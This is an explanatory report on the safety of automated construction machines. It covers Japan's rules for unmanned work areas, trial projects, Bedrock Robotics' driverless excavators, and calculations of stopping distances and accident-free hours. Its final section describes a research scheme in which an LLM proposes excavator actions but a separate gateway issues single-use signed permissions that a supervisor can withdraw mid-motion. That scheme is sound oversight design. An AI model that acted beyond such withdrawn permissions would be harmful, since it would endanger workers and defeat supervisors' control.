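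The contractor has primary responsibility for safety on the site, which makes sense because the manufacturer can't know, for example, that a footpath runs behind an embankment. But the contractor can't see inside the control software, so each needs to tell the other what it knows. The Japan Federation of Construction Contractors, which represents large builders, told the labour ministry's experts that it is still unclear who is liable when an unmanned machine moves unexpectedly and causes damage.

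One company may have several of these roles. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, a joint venture led by Kajima uses standard rollers, bulldozers and dump trucks converted for automatic work. A contractor that converts its own machines would also be their manufacturer, so it would carry out both risk assessments in Version 2.0. Its engineers know the machines well, but nobody from another firm has to question their assumptions. An outside reviewer would be useful in such cases.

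### The contractor's plan

Before work starts, the contractor must write a 14-item plan that describes the automated work, the areas, the machines and the schedule from delivery to removal. The plan also covers the safety measures, the chain of responsibility, the contacts for normal work and emergencies, and how the contractor trains people and records the training.

Four of the items cover inspections, breakdowns, refuelling or charging, and attachment changes. These need particular attention because people have to approach the machine each time. A plan that keeps everyone 50 metres away during compaction is incomplete if a mechanic can later walk up to the roller without knowing whether it can restart.

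The safety measures in the plan come from a risk assessment in the style of ISO 12100. The contractor has to repeat this assessment if the plan or the site conditions change. Heavy rain on a new embankment could be such a change, because the edge might no longer support the roller.

The rules also require the contractor to define how machines enter and leave the unmanned area, including the checks before automatic work begins, such as the accuracy of satellite positioning. Site staff need radios or other equipment for instant contact. New workers must learn where they may not go, and people involved in automated work must learn how to enter the unmanned area in an emergency.

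### Required and recommended measures

The wording of Version 1.0 distinguishes measures that a contractor or developer "must" take from those that are "desirable". In some cases, it's only desirable to consider whether a measure is needed:

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A system that stops the machine | More than one way to stop it |
| Lost communications | Automatic stop, and a safety check around the machine before its release | No further measure |
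| Starting the engine | A safety check around the machine, which must stay still after the engine starts | Engine controls and an emergency stop on any remote control |
| Status light | A light or similar display in a visible place, with an exception for sites that people can hardly enter | Display of automatic mode, remote mode, engine power, radio connection and faults |
| Second radio channel for stopping | Nothing | Considering whether it's needed, if there are several emergency stops |
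| Detection of people and obstacles | Nothing | Considering whether it's needed |
| Watching the area | A named person in charge, if the contractor has the area watched | Having it watched |

The Japanese rules require a check after communications are lost, so a restored signal alone doesn't release the machine. This addresses the kind of failure seen at Christmas Creek, where a truck reversed into another after its connection returned. However, a stop only has to hold the machine still, for example with its brakes, and the engine may keep running. That is enough for a roller on level ground but not for an excavator holding up a full bucket.

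The emergency stop requirement specifies no response time or performance level. Version 1.0 refers contractors to the labour ministry's separate guidelines on functional safety, but contractors still have to choose the grade. In March 2025, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism planned to spend at least another two years studying what functions the machines need.

The rules should require a second radio channel for the stop command, rather than only recommend considering one. If the only stop command travels through the same receiver and computer as the driving commands, a frozen computer can block both. The automatic stop for a lost radio link may not help, because the link is still working. One comment that the ministry collected during its field tests of new machines called for a separate channel, and the Japan Construction Equipment Manufacturers Association listed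 a stop independent of the control system among the necessary measures. Since the association represents the companies that build the machines, they would probably not resist a requirement much, although it would add cost.

Manufacturers use different colours and numbers of status lights. One developer doubted that many people could read every company's lights, and others asked for common colours and flashing patterns. Without these, a worker who moves to another site may read an "automatic" light as "fault". None of the five recommended indications means "safe to approach", which was the information the two truck operators in Western Australia lacked. An engine-off light comes closest. The contractors' federation says its members switch off a faulty machine's engine before anyone goes in, and stop every machine if several are working together.

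The rules give the least protection to a person who walks into the unmanned area by mistake. The contractor has to mark the boundary and train the workers, but the rules only recommend detecting people and monitoring the area. A delivery driver who misunderstands the barricade could therefore encounter a machine that can't detect people while nobody is watching the screen. The risk assessment might still show that detection is needed, and some of the trial projects fitted laser scanners, lidar or a system that senses electronic tags.

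The rules would be stronger if they required detection wherever the public could easily get in, though there is a reasonable argument against making it compulsory everywhere. The Japan Construction Machinery and Construction Association warned the labour ministry's experts that equipping machines for every conceivable case would raise costs and hold back development. A closed gate may do more for safety than an expensive sensor at a dam in an uninhabited valley, but leaving the sensor out is much harder to justify beside a road with a footpath.

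### The Tamashima–Kasaoka road embankment

The road works at Tamashima–Kasaoka in western Japan are a simple example of separation. The contractor, Fujita, was improving a 1,100-metre stretch, with 130,000 cubic metres of excavation and 240,000 of fill. According to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, automatic work covered a section of this stretch 150 metres long and 35 metres wide.

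Human drivers brought the soil in 10-tonne dump trucks and spread it with a bulldozer that had automatic blade control. One Sakai roller then compacted the layer automatically, changing lanes and recording the compaction. When it finished a section, the team moved the roller and a mobile control cabin to the next. An operator in the cabin could switch the roller between automatic and remote control.

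Compaction suits this arrangement because the roller can work alone after the bulldozer has finished a strip and left. The contractor physically marked the unmanned area, and the roller's path was simple enough to check on a map.

The ministry lists the intended benefits as less travel to the site, one person running several machines, and uniform compaction regardless of the operator's experience, but it gives no measurements for any of them. The project used only one automatic roller, so it couldn't show that one person can run several machines. The ministry also doesn't report how often the roller stopped or needed help, which would have been easy to record and more useful to the next contractor.

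### The Komatsu beach project

Yoshimitsu-gumi, a regional contractor, carried out the work in the city of Komatsu, on the Sea of Japan. One operator ran both a remotely controlled excavator and a self-driving crawler dump. The system used a mobile-phone connection and an on-site Wi-Fi network.

The automated and remote work covered only 1,580 cubic metres, a tenth of the material for the beach. The team fell slightly short of its target of about 200 cubic metres a day. At that rate, the trial amounted to little more than eight days of work. The operators took about a week to get used to the system, so much of the result may reflect work done while they were still learning.

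The work took about 1.5 times as long as usual, but it may still have saved labour. If the conventional method takes two operators one day, one operator working 1.5 times as long would use 1.5 person-days instead of two, a saving of 25 percent. But if a second person had to watch the unmanned area throughout, the total would be three person-days, an increase of 50 percent. The ministry doesn't say how many people were involved, so it's unclear which case applies.

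The safety benefit is easier to see. Waves can wash over the site in winter, and the operator was safe from them in a heated room instead of a cab on the beach, whatever the speed of the work. But a remotely controlled dump truck would also have kept the driver off the beach, so the benefit comes from remote control as much as from automation.

### Nine projects without a serious accident

The number of ministry projects with automated work rose from four in fiscal 2024 to nine in fiscal 2025, according to 国土交通省's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026), a press release on its programme to automate construction. Three of the first four were dam contracts, and the other was for erosion control. The nine in fiscal 2025 also included river, road and coastal works, and more of them went to regional contractors. The number of remotely controlled projects rose from 21 to 41.

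The projects vary so much that the number of projects gives very little indication of how many hours the machines worked. At Naruse, three people in a control room 400 kilometres away ran 14 automatic machines day and night. On the Monobe River in southern Japan, one 11-tonne crawler dump carried soil up to 380 metres between two excavators with operators in their cabs.

In March 2026, the ministry reported that it had found no serious workplace accidents on the projects of either year. That is good news but weak evidence. If each project had a probability p of a serious accident, the chance of 13 projects without one would be

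(1 − p)¹³

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.21. So even if one project in five had a serious accident, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 13 finished without one. Conventional projects of this size usually finish without a serious accident too, so the record can't show that automation is safer. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the ministry made its statement before the fiscal year had ended, and long-running projects may be counted in both years' totals.

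The ministry would learn more from smaller events, such as a machine leaving its area and stopping in the buffer. Nobody is hurt, but the first safeguard has failed and the second has worked. The ministry could require every project to report such crossings, along with lost connections, people found in the unmanned area, and operating hours. Nine projects might produce dozens of these reports in a year, enough to show which safeguards need work.

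### The case for separation and its cost

There is a strong case for keeping people and machines apart while person detection is unreliable. A scanner has to detect every person even in dust, rain and darkness, whereas a fence works the same way in all these conditions and a foreman can inspect it in a few minutes. The equipment manufacturers told the labour ministry's experts that a machine can't fully prevent contact by itself, so contractors have to set up and enforce unmanned areas. The machinery and construction association said that the industry intends to separate people from machines for both autonomous and remote work. It also argued that some existing duties, such as posting a signaller, make no sense where no people are present.

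The main drawback is the space a buffer takes up. The automatic strip at Tamashima–Kasaoka measured 5,250 square metres. An illustrative 5-metre buffer on every side would increase the closed area by 37 percent, to 7,200 square metres. The same buffer would more than double the closed area of a plot 20 metres square, from 400 to 900 square metres. A trench along a city street has no room for such a buffer, and a fence strong enough to replace it might block traffic.

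Separation also makes the work less flexible. A surveyor who wants to check a level has to wait for the machines to stop, and a crew can't lay pipe behind an excavator while it digs the next few metres. Contractors can separate people and machines by time instead, for example by running the roller while the crew is at lunch. That saves space, but someone has to confirm at each handover that everyone has left. Workers who are delayed by a boundary many times a day will also be tempted to cross it.

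Japan has not finished its rules for automated machines working in the same space as people. In March 2026, the land ministry made such mixed work a separate category and marked its safety rules as still to be considered. The labour ministry set up a panel of experts on unmanned machines in November 2025. The panel's interim report of 29 June 2026 has a chapter on mixing people and machines and on zones with controlled access. The report sorts safety measures into four groups according to the surroundings and how the machine is controlled, and discusses who should be legally responsible for taking them. The labour ministry will next consider putting safety duties and qualifications into law.

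Mixed work also needs a different kind of hazard analysis. Tadahiro Shibutani of Yokohama National University led a labour ministry-funded study of the risks to people who work with automated construction machines. He argues that methods based on the failure of single parts work poorly for automated systems whose parts interact in many ways. His group therefore combined STPA, the method SafeAI used, with a step-by-step study of how workers' actions could deviate from the plan. For example, a worker making room for a pipe might step back towards an excavator just as the machine begins to swing. This could happen even when the machine is working as designed and the worker is doing an ordinary job. If the rules are to allow mixed work, they will have to make detecting people a requirement rather than something contractors only need to consider.

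## Excavators working without an operator or barriers in the United States

Japan has put off its rules for automated machines that share ground with people. Bedrock Robotics says its machines already do so in the United States. The company makes a retrofit kit that lets an excavator dig with an empty cab. On 17 August, Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its excavators were working on customers' sites with nobody at the controls, alongside other equipment and without barriers.

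Almost all public information about these machines comes from the company, its customers or its investors, so nobody outside those groups has checked most of the claims below.

### Bedrock's sites and the work there

The company named three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, an earthwork site of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a job of 1.2 million cubic yards (about 920,000 cubic metres) with Zachry Construction. It did not give the number of machines or their operating hours.

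The excavators do the rough early work. In *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), Bedrock's technology chief, Kevin Peterson, listed clearing, preparing for foundations, and "cut and fill", which means digging away high ground to fill low ground. These are sensible jobs to start with because large earthworks usually have more open space and fewer people on foot than a street or a half-finished building.

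Bedrock advertises a same-day retrofit kit for machines that contractors already own, but so far it has deployed only new excavators that it fitted and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expects Bedrock's system to be running on contractors' machines by the end of 2026. A worn swing brake or a sticky valve lengthens the stop, so a stopping distance measured on a new excavator doesn't apply to one with 10,000 hours of wear. Bedrock would have to repeat the stopping test on every machine it converts.

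Haydon, an Arizona contractor, is using the system on a remote site in Texas and plans to test it on trenches and with larger machines, according to The Next Web's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M as its self-driving excavators win paid work* (2026). The work will also become harder, because trenching brings pipe crews close to the bucket.

### One learned model from camera to bucket

A rack on the cab roof holds lidar, satellite positioning equipment, inertial sensors and eight cameras, and a computer in the cab processes the data (Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*). A site manager sets the plan, and a machine-learning model then perceives the surroundings, plans the motion and carries out the task. Bedrock calls the model "end-to-end", which usually means that developers train all the steps from sensor data to movement together.

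In a conventional chain, the perception software produces an explicit result, such as a person 7 metres away on the left, which engineers can compare with where the person stood. An end-to-end model may produce no such result, or one that only partly determines what the arm does. Engineers can still test the arm's movements, but finding out why a movement was wrong is harder.

At an MIT workshop, Gianpiero Negri (2026), who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon, said that the classical machine-safety standards assume that designers fully specify a machine's behaviour beforehand, that engineers can list its possible faults, and that validation happens once. He argued that none of these assumptions holds for learning robots in fleets of a million or more. Bedrock's fleet is far smaller, but one-time validation already suits it poorly, because the company promises capabilities that "improve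 continuously" (Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World*) and each new version of the model needs testing.

A separate safety layer would limit the damage from the model's mistakes. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes one for unmanned ground vehicles. The layer enforces rules such as a minimum distance from people, and slows or stops a vehicle that breaks them. It is independent of all other systems, so engineers can test it by itself. The institute says the layer reduces the need for protective barriers, so Bedrock's claim isn't technically far-fetched.

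No public information shows whether the excavators now at work have such a layer. In *Onboard Platform*, a job advert that has since closed, Bedrock Robotics sought an engineer to develop a "Safety computer" with a lock-step processor. Two cores in such a processor run the same instructions, and a mismatch between their results exposes a hardware fault. This check would not catch the error if a neural network mistakes a kneeling worker for a boulder, because both cores would compute the same wrong answer.

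### The year of supervised testing

Bedrock Robotics says it removed the operators after a year of testing on active sites under human supervision. The best-documented part was ordinary production work on a 130-acre site where Sundt was preparing the ground for a factory. Bedrock reports that by November 2025 the machines had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards there, loading dump trucks driven by people, and that it had installed its system on models from 20 to 80 tons. Sundt's project manager told the trade magazine ENR that the whole job involved about 700,000 cubic yards and that Bedrock's excavators made up about 10 percent of the utilization.

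At an assumed 200 cubic yards an hour, an excavator would take about 325 hours to load 65,000 cubic yards. The full year of testing must have taken many more hours, since it continued for another nine months and included other sites.

In February 2026, human operators were still supervising the machines at Champion Site Prep, according to its chief executive in *Startup que convierte máquinas de construcción en autónomas con inteligencia artificial*, a New York Times report published in translation by El País (Uruguay). Six months later, Champion was one of the three contractors running machines with no one in the cab.

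Supervised work can produce very good evidence if someone records it. Each time the person in the cab takes over, the developer learns about a situation the software didn't handle. The most useful record would show whether the excavator reacted before the supervisor did each time someone came near. Bedrock concludes that its machines "have proven their readiness", but it hasn't published the number of interventions or its criterion for removing the supervisor. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often supervisors were still intervening in the last month of testing.

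### What "too close" and "clear" have to mean

Bedrock's central safety claim is that the excavator stops automatically if a person or an "unauthorized object" gets too close, and stays stopped until the area is clear. The company therefore sees no need for barriers. To check the claim, a tester would first need to know what counts as an unauthorized object, how close is too close, and when the area counts as clear.

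The word "unauthorized" implies that some objects may come close, since a dump truck can't be loaded from 20 meters away. But if the truck's driver climbs down to look at a tailgate, the driver is immediately within reach of the bucket, with no approach for the sensors to detect. Permission for the truck therefore can't extend to anyone on foot beside it.

The definition of "clear" matters even more, because it determines when the arm starts again. Suppose the excavator stops for an approaching mechanic, who then kneels behind a track to look at a leak. If the sensors no longer detect anyone and the software treats the area as clear, the arm will start moving with the mechanic next to it, much as the two haul trucks in Western Australia drove off while operators were boarding. An automatic restart is reasonable after the sensors have followed a passer-by out of the zone. If they lose track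 of someone inside it, a person should have to confirm that the area is empty. Bedrock hasn't said which rule its machines follow.

A human supervisor still oversees the work and can intervene, according to Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*. Peterson told Oitzman that the system also checks whether it is making progress and will "call home if it gets stuck". This should work for a bucket caught on a boulder, but it is less useful when the software has no sign of trouble, as might happen if an excavator kept making progress while digging away the ground under its own tracks. How many machines one supervisor watches and how quickly that person can stop one are also not public.

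### An earlier trenching excavator with more safeguards

Another American start-up put driverless excavators to work some years before Bedrock did, with more protection around them. *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching (ID6)*, a 2023 case study for EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, describes the system without naming the company. Excavators fitted with the company's kit dig long, repetitive trenches, such as those for cables at rural solar farms.

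An operator decides where the trench goes and sets a geofence, a boundary in satellite coordinates that the excavator may not leave. Someone also has to start the machine and the digging before the software can take over. The system has wired and wireless emergency stops around the site, a proximity radar, alarms and status lights. When the cameras detect a person in the safety zone, the system classifies what it has detected in less than a second and pauses the excavator.

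| | Trenching excavator (2023) | Bedrock's excavators (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Geofence, with physical barriers to mark it | No barriers needed, according to the company |
| Start of work | An operator starts the machine and the digging | A site manager sets the plan |
| Emergency stops | Wired and wireless, around the site | No public description |
| Reaction to people | Detection in under a second, then a pause | Automatic stop, with no published time or distance |
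| Training | Two to three weeks for operators, a safety briefing for everyone on site | No public description |

The extra safeguards protect against different failures. A geofence limits where the excavator can go if its planning is wrong, but it doesn't keep people out. A physical barrier keeps people out, or at least marks where the danger begins. An emergency stop on a post lets a worker who sees a colleague in trouble stop the machine without calling a control room. Each of these can still prevent an injury if the cameras miss someone.

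Some sites may not have had physical barriers. EU-OSHA lists them among the eight safety measures but also reports that some clients initially distrusted excavators that worked "without a visible barrier". Any site that relied on the geofence alone would be more like Bedrock's arrangement than the table suggests.

The start-up said it had received no reports of accidents. This is weak evidence because it comes from interviews within the company, with no figure for operating hours. The training set contains more than 1.7 million example pedestrians, but its size doesn't indicate how many people the detector misses. A developer has to measure that on images and scenes the network hasn't trained on.

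For city work where other pipes and cables are already buried, the start-up still relies on skilled operators, who can feel the resistance of a water pipe through the controls. Its account of this work is more informative because it goes against its commercial interest. Bedrock will face the same limit if its trench work moves into built-up areas.

The start-up told the interviewers that some federal rules and industry standards were too vague or too old for such a system. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, doesn't certify excavators before they go to work, so in practice the developer and the contractor decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

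### How far away the machine has to react

Without a barrier, the distance at which the excavator reacts does the work of a fence. The distance needed is

S = vT + m

where v is the speed at which the person and the machine approach each other, T is the total response time, from the moment the person crosses the detection line until the machine stands still, and m is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. If the machine slows down during T, its part of the distance has to come from the braking formula used earlier.

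Bedrock hasn't published its distances, but the excavator maker Develon has announced distances for an optional system that assists an operator in the cab. The system uses six cameras and three radars with a range of 13 metres, according to the trade outlet Plant & Civil Engineer. It slows the machine when someone is within 6 metres and stops it at 4 metres.

If a person walks towards the excavator at 1.6 metres per second while the arm isn't swinging towards them, a total response time of 1.5 seconds and a margin of half a metre require a distance of 1.6 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.9 metres. (The walking speed, response time and margin are assumed values, not Develon's.) A 4-metre zone leaves about a metre to spare and would be enough for a response time of up to about 2.2 seconds. If detection took one second of that, about 1.2 seconds would remain for the valves and brakes to act.

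The result changes when the bucket swings towards the person, because both are closing the gap. The next table assumes a half-second delay before braking, braking at 4 metres per second squared, the same walking speed and margin, and a bucket that moves in a straight line.

| Bucket speed (m/s) | Person walks (m) | Bucket travels (m) | Distance needed, with margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
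| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

On these assumptions, a 4-metre stop zone protects a person only if the bucket moves at about 2.3 metres per second or less. At 8 metres per second, even the 13-metre detection range would be too short.

The slow-down zone solves this when only the person is approaching. They take 1.25 seconds to walk from the 6-metre line to the 4-metre line, which gives the arm time to slow. But if the bucket is also moving towards them at 4 metres per second, the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second and shrinks from 6 metres to 4 in 0.36 seconds, before the arm has begun to slow. Even full braking from the 6-metre line would be too late, since the table shows that stopping in time requires 6.9 metres.

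All of these distances are measured from the bucket, but a detection zone may be measured from the body of the machine. Develon did not specify in its announcement which applies. For example, if the body extends 3 metres from the centre of rotation and the bucket is working 9 metres from the centre, a 4-metre stop zone around the body would end 7 metres from the centre. Someone standing 9 metres from the centre would then be 2 metres outside the stop zone and directly in the bucket's path.

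A developer can avoid this by keeping people out of the whole circle the bucket can reach. For the arm in the example, which stops from 4 metres per second in 1.5 seconds, the detection line has to be 9 + 2.9 = 11.9 metres from the centre. Anyone who crosses the line is then still outside the bucket's reach when the arm stops, whichever way it was swinging. The area inside the line is about 445 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court, and the excavator would stop for every person who walked into it. This may happen a few times a day on a large earthwork site, but it would happen constantly next to a pipe crew.

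The circle also contains the truck that the excavator is loading, which can hide a person. If someone steps out from behind it 3 metres from the bucket, the same formula allows a bucket speed of only about 1.5 metres per second. The excavator should therefore swing slowly near anything large enough to hide a person, even when its sensors detect nobody.

Develon's zones still suit their purpose because an operator in the cab is also watching. The automatic stop acts only on swinging and reversing, and the operator is responsible for driving forward and lowering the arm. If the cab is empty, the stop must cover every movement that could injure someone. Bedrock could replace all the assumed values here with measurements from a few days on a test ground.

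### What event-free hours can show

A developer can also point to its record, and the rule of thumb for rare events limits what that record can show. The rule assumes that serious events happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in n hours is then

e^(−λn)

The 95 percent upper limit is the event rate λ at which the chance of no events in n hours falls to 5 percent. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about three million hours without an event to show that the rate is below one per million hours. If one event happens in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

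Applied to the work reported so far, the formula gives these limits:

| Record | Hours | Highest rate it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless roller in Texas, 30 days at an assumed 10 hours a day | 300 | One event per 100 hours |
| Bedrock's 65,000 cubic yards, at an assumed 200 an hour | 325 | About one per 110 hours |
| Bedrock's "tens of thousands of hours", assumed to be 50,000 and free of events | 50,000 | About one per 17,000 hours |
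| Record needed for a limit of one per million hours | 3,000,000 | One per million hours |

The roller is part of a trial by the start-up Crewline on an airport extension in Austin. According to its contractor, it had no accidents in 30 days (Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver*). Even a rather dangerous roller would probably have no accidents in that time, so this record is little evidence that the roller is safe.

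Bedrock says it trained its model "across tens of thousands of hours in the field". A person may have been at the controls for some of those hours while the system recorded what the operator did. Such hours would not show how the excavator behaves by itself. Even if the excavators had worked 50,000 autonomous hours with no event, as the table generously assumes, the true rate could be as high as one serious event every eight years for a machine working 2,000 hours a year. A record of this length can't support the "superhuman safety" promised in the company profile in Bedrock Robotics' *Safety Engineer*, another job advert.

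A hundred excavators each working 2,000 hours a year would take 15 years to accumulate three million hours, while a thousand would take 18 months. But the formula assumes a constant rate, and both the software and the sites change. Hours on open ground in Texas are weak evidence of safety when digging a trench in a street, and hours with last year's model count toward the new model only if the new one has been shown to be at least as safe.

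As on the Japanese projects, a developer would learn more from smaller events, such as near misses in which an arm stops with less than a metre to spare. If the machines had 30 near misses in 10,000 hours, the rate would be 3 per 1,000 hours, with a 95 percent range of about 2 to 4.3. If a software update then raised the rate to 9, the developer would see the change within months. This requires a fixed definition of a near miss and a complete count, including the embarrassing ones.

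### Evidence that is missing

Bedrock doesn't appear to have published a safety case, an independent assessment, detection rates or stopping distances for its excavators. There also appear to be no public reports of incidents involving them. The lack of reports is mildly encouraging, because a death on a construction site would be hard to keep quiet and American employers must report work-related deaths to OSHA. They don't have to report near misses, such as an arm stopping just short of someone, so those could have happened without becoming public.

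Documents may exist that the public can't see. A large contractor like Sundt very likely asked questions before letting an excavator without an operator onto its site, and its insurers probably did too. Bedrock Robotics also clearly knows which disciplines it needs. In one job advert, it asks for experience with hazard analysis and the functional-safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, and warns that the system will work "in close proximity to people". It had appointed a head of evaluation by February (Bedrock Robotics, 2026).

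Bedrock Robotics was still hiring for central safety roles when it began running excavators with empty cabs. It advertised for a *Head of Validation and Systems Engineering* (2026) and a *Senior Functional Safety Engineer (Hardware)* (2026) on 7 August, ten days before it announced the deployments, and for a *Systems Engineer, Safety* (2026) on 9 September. Growing companies advertise all the time, and these may be additional posts, so the adverts don't show that safety work was left undone, or that the company complied with any standard.

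People who work near the machine but didn't buy it have the strongest claim to the evidence. A surveyor from another firm can't read Sundt's confidential files. A few pages could list the reaction distance, the stopping distances on dry and wet ground, the share of test approaches that the detector missed, and the rule for restarting. This would give the surveyor most of the information that matters and reveal little about how the model works.

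### The argument that delay costs lives

The best argument for using driverless excavators now is that excavator accidents kill operators. In July 2025, a contractor was driving an excavator at a granite quarry in California when it toppled forward and the cab landed on a boulder, killing him (*July 29, 2025 Fatality*, published by MSHA, the federal mine safety regulator). His foreman had assigned him that morning to dig out boulders and sort dirt, according to MSHA's final report. If the cab had been empty, the fall would have wrecked the excavator without killing him.

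Brian Kleiner, who directs Virginia Tech's school of construction, believes that some safety systems are so risky that they are bound to fail eventually, and that the industry should remove the danger through automation (*Hazard prevention isn't enough. Construction must automate and eliminate danger*, 2026). ISO 12100 also puts removing a hazard first. Human operators also get tired and have blind spots, while eight cameras and a lidar can cover every side of the machine all day.

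Bedrock adds that construction has 7.5 percent of the American workforce and 20 percent of the workplace deaths. The second figure includes all construction deaths, such as falls from roofs, so it is a poor measure of the danger from excavators. The 91 deaths involving vehicles and mobile equipment in 2023 are more relevant. Removing the operator from the cab could have prevented only some of the 26 in which the victim wasn't on foot. Most of the deaths that autonomous excavators might prevent are among the other 65, in which the victim was on foot. Preventing those depends on the excavator detecting people better than an operator does, and Bedrock has published no figures on that.

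Some deaths around excavation would happen whether or not the excavator has an operator. In March 2026, a concrete retaining wall collapsed into a trench and crushed a contractor (MSHA's *March 3, 2026 Fatality*). A driverless excavator could have dug the same trench beside that wall.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Assume that excavators kill 20 construction workers a year and that replacing every excavator with a driverless one would halve that number. If a year's delay now pushed back the whole changeover by a year, 10 more workers would die. This is the strongest version of the argument against delay. The direct effect of the early machines is much smaller. If they did 1 percent of the work, over ten years they would save one life, or cause two extra deaths if they turned out to be twice as dangerous as manned excavators.

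The main benefit of an early fleet is what developers learn from it, which depends on careful records. If they run a fleet for a year without counting near misses, they take the risk but lose much of what they could have learned. An early death could also delay the technology longer than a year of testing would have.

The argument also compares driverless excavators with the wrong alternative. Contractors can already buy manned machines that stop for people, such as Develon's, and these may prevent some of the deaths of people on foot. Contractors can also remove the operator and keep a barrier. With that arrangement, the driver at the quarry would have been safe, and a fence would still have stood between the excavator and a worker the cameras missed. Large earthwork sites like those in Bedrock's announcement usually have room for a barrier. Barriers take time and money, since crews have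 to move them as the digging advances and trucks need a way in. The contractor has to weigh that against the risk to people on foot, but it doesn't justify removing the barrier before anyone has shown how reliably the excavator detects people.

The most important tests would not take long either. With a dummy on a motorised sled and an assumed three minutes per approach, one excavator could complete the 3,000 approaches needed to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 in 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Ten excavators could test all 60 combinations of posture, light and dust from the earlier example in five to six months. A miss rate of one in 1,000 would still be too high without other protection, because if ten people a day came close, the detector would miss one about every 100 working days. The excavator would therefore also need an independent safety layer, tested separately, before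 the barriers were removed.

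## An excavator directed by a language model

Bedrock's excavators work from a plan that a site manager enters. Researchers are also trying to let people direct construction machines in ordinary sentences. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (2026), for example, describes how to coordinate several machines using behaviour trees (branching sets of instructions) written by a large language model (LLM). A supervisor directing a single excavator could type "put the spoil on the north heap", and the LLM would turn this into a task, a destination and a speed.

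The LLM can misread an instruction, but even a correct plan can become dangerous when the site changes. Suppose the supervisor approves a dump on the north heap, then closes the heap to let a surveyor onto it while the loaded bucket is swinging that way. The motion would pass a mechanical check because it is still within the limits of the joints, cylinders and oil flow, but the soil would land on the surveyor.

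Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues at universities in Finland and South Korea propose a way to withdraw permission from an excavator while it is working (*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, preprint, October 2026). They tested it on a simulated 30-tonne machine.

### Why one check is not enough

A system can check the supervisor's permission when it approves the plan, when the motion starts, and while the arm is moving. In one simulated test, the supervisor closed the site half a second after approval, and the motion started about half a second later. When the gateway (the program that decides whether a motion may start) checked permission only at approval, the excavator delivered the full load into the closed site.

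A second check when the motion starts detects this case but not a closure during the motion. In the simulation, the bucket began to empty 11.3 seconds after the motion started, which is long enough for someone to close the site.

The LLM is unlikely to notice such a change in time. *Tripwire* (2026) explains that a robot agent that works in turns typically regains control only after the action it called has finished. If that action is a complete swing and dump, the LLM gets its next turn when the soil is already on the ground. Separate software therefore has to monitor the permission during the motion.

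### A permission for one exact motion

Heydari Shahna and colleagues divide the work between the supervisor, the LLM and several ordinary programs:

1. The supervisor issues a mission contract, which lists where the excavator may work, which tasks it may do and the numerical limits, such as speed. Each change gives the contract a new version.
2. The LLM proposes an action, for instance a dump on the north heap at a certain speed. It can't move the machine itself.
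3. A program computes the exact motion, meaning the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket at every moment. Another program checks this motion against the limits of the joints, cylinders and oil flow.
4. The gateway issues a lease, which is a permission for a single use. The lease contains digital fingerprints of the action, the motion, the starting position and the contract, along with an expiry time. The gateway signs it with a secret key so that it can detect any alteration.
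5. Just before the motion starts, the gateway compares the fingerprints again and checks that the permission is still valid. It then marks the lease as used and releases the motion.

During the last step, the gateway locks the contract and the list of withdrawn permissions, so a closure cannot take effect during the check. The gateway refuses the motion if the closure takes effect before the check, and the monitoring has to catch it if the closure takes effect afterward.

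The lease covers one motion because permission for a destination is too broad. An arm can reach the north heap by swinging left over empty ground or right over a crew, and only one of these paths may have passed the checks. In another simulated test, the gateway received a motion that was acceptable by itself but was for a different destination from the approved one. The full method rejected the motion, but a simpler gateway, which checked only the mission limits and the mechanics, carried it out. Each lease also works only once, so a lost confirmation can't cause a second dump.

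A simpler scheme uses only version numbers. In *NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, each command carries the version of the permission under which the system issued it. The version changes when someone withdraws the permission, so commands still in the queue become invalid. However, the version number alone doesn't identify which motion somebody checked.

### How much the arm may move before the start

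A loaded arm never stays perfectly still, so the gateway can't require the excavator to be in exactly the same position as at approval. In the loaded simulations, the arm had moved before all 52 delayed starts, by at most 0.0033 radians. A rule that required an exact match would have rejected all of them.

The method instead calculates a tolerance from the motion itself. At 81 points in each phase, it measures how much further each joint could turn before that joint or a cylinder reached its limit. It takes the smallest of these margins, m, and subtracts an allowance for movement between the points:

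ρ = m − vΔt/2

Here v is the highest speed of any joint and Δt is the longest time between two points. With illustrative values of 0.12 radians for m, 0.4 radians per second for v and 0.05 seconds for Δt, the tolerance ρ is 0.11 radians. The calculation is approximate because it treats the relation between joint angles and cylinder lengths as linear near each point.

For the simulated motions, the tolerance was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees. Develon's brochure *DX300LC-7K* describes a real excavator of the same class, whose bucket reaches up to 10.725 metres from the centre of rotation. If all of the allowed error were in the swing, the bucket could be more than a metre to one side and the gateway would still accept it.

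The tolerance therefore keeps the machine within its own limits, but it doesn't protect a wall half a metre from the bucket's path. Either the supervisor has to leave room for the tolerance when drawing the boundaries of a dumping area, or the developer has to set a tighter tolerance near people and structures.

### Tests with invalid and valid commands

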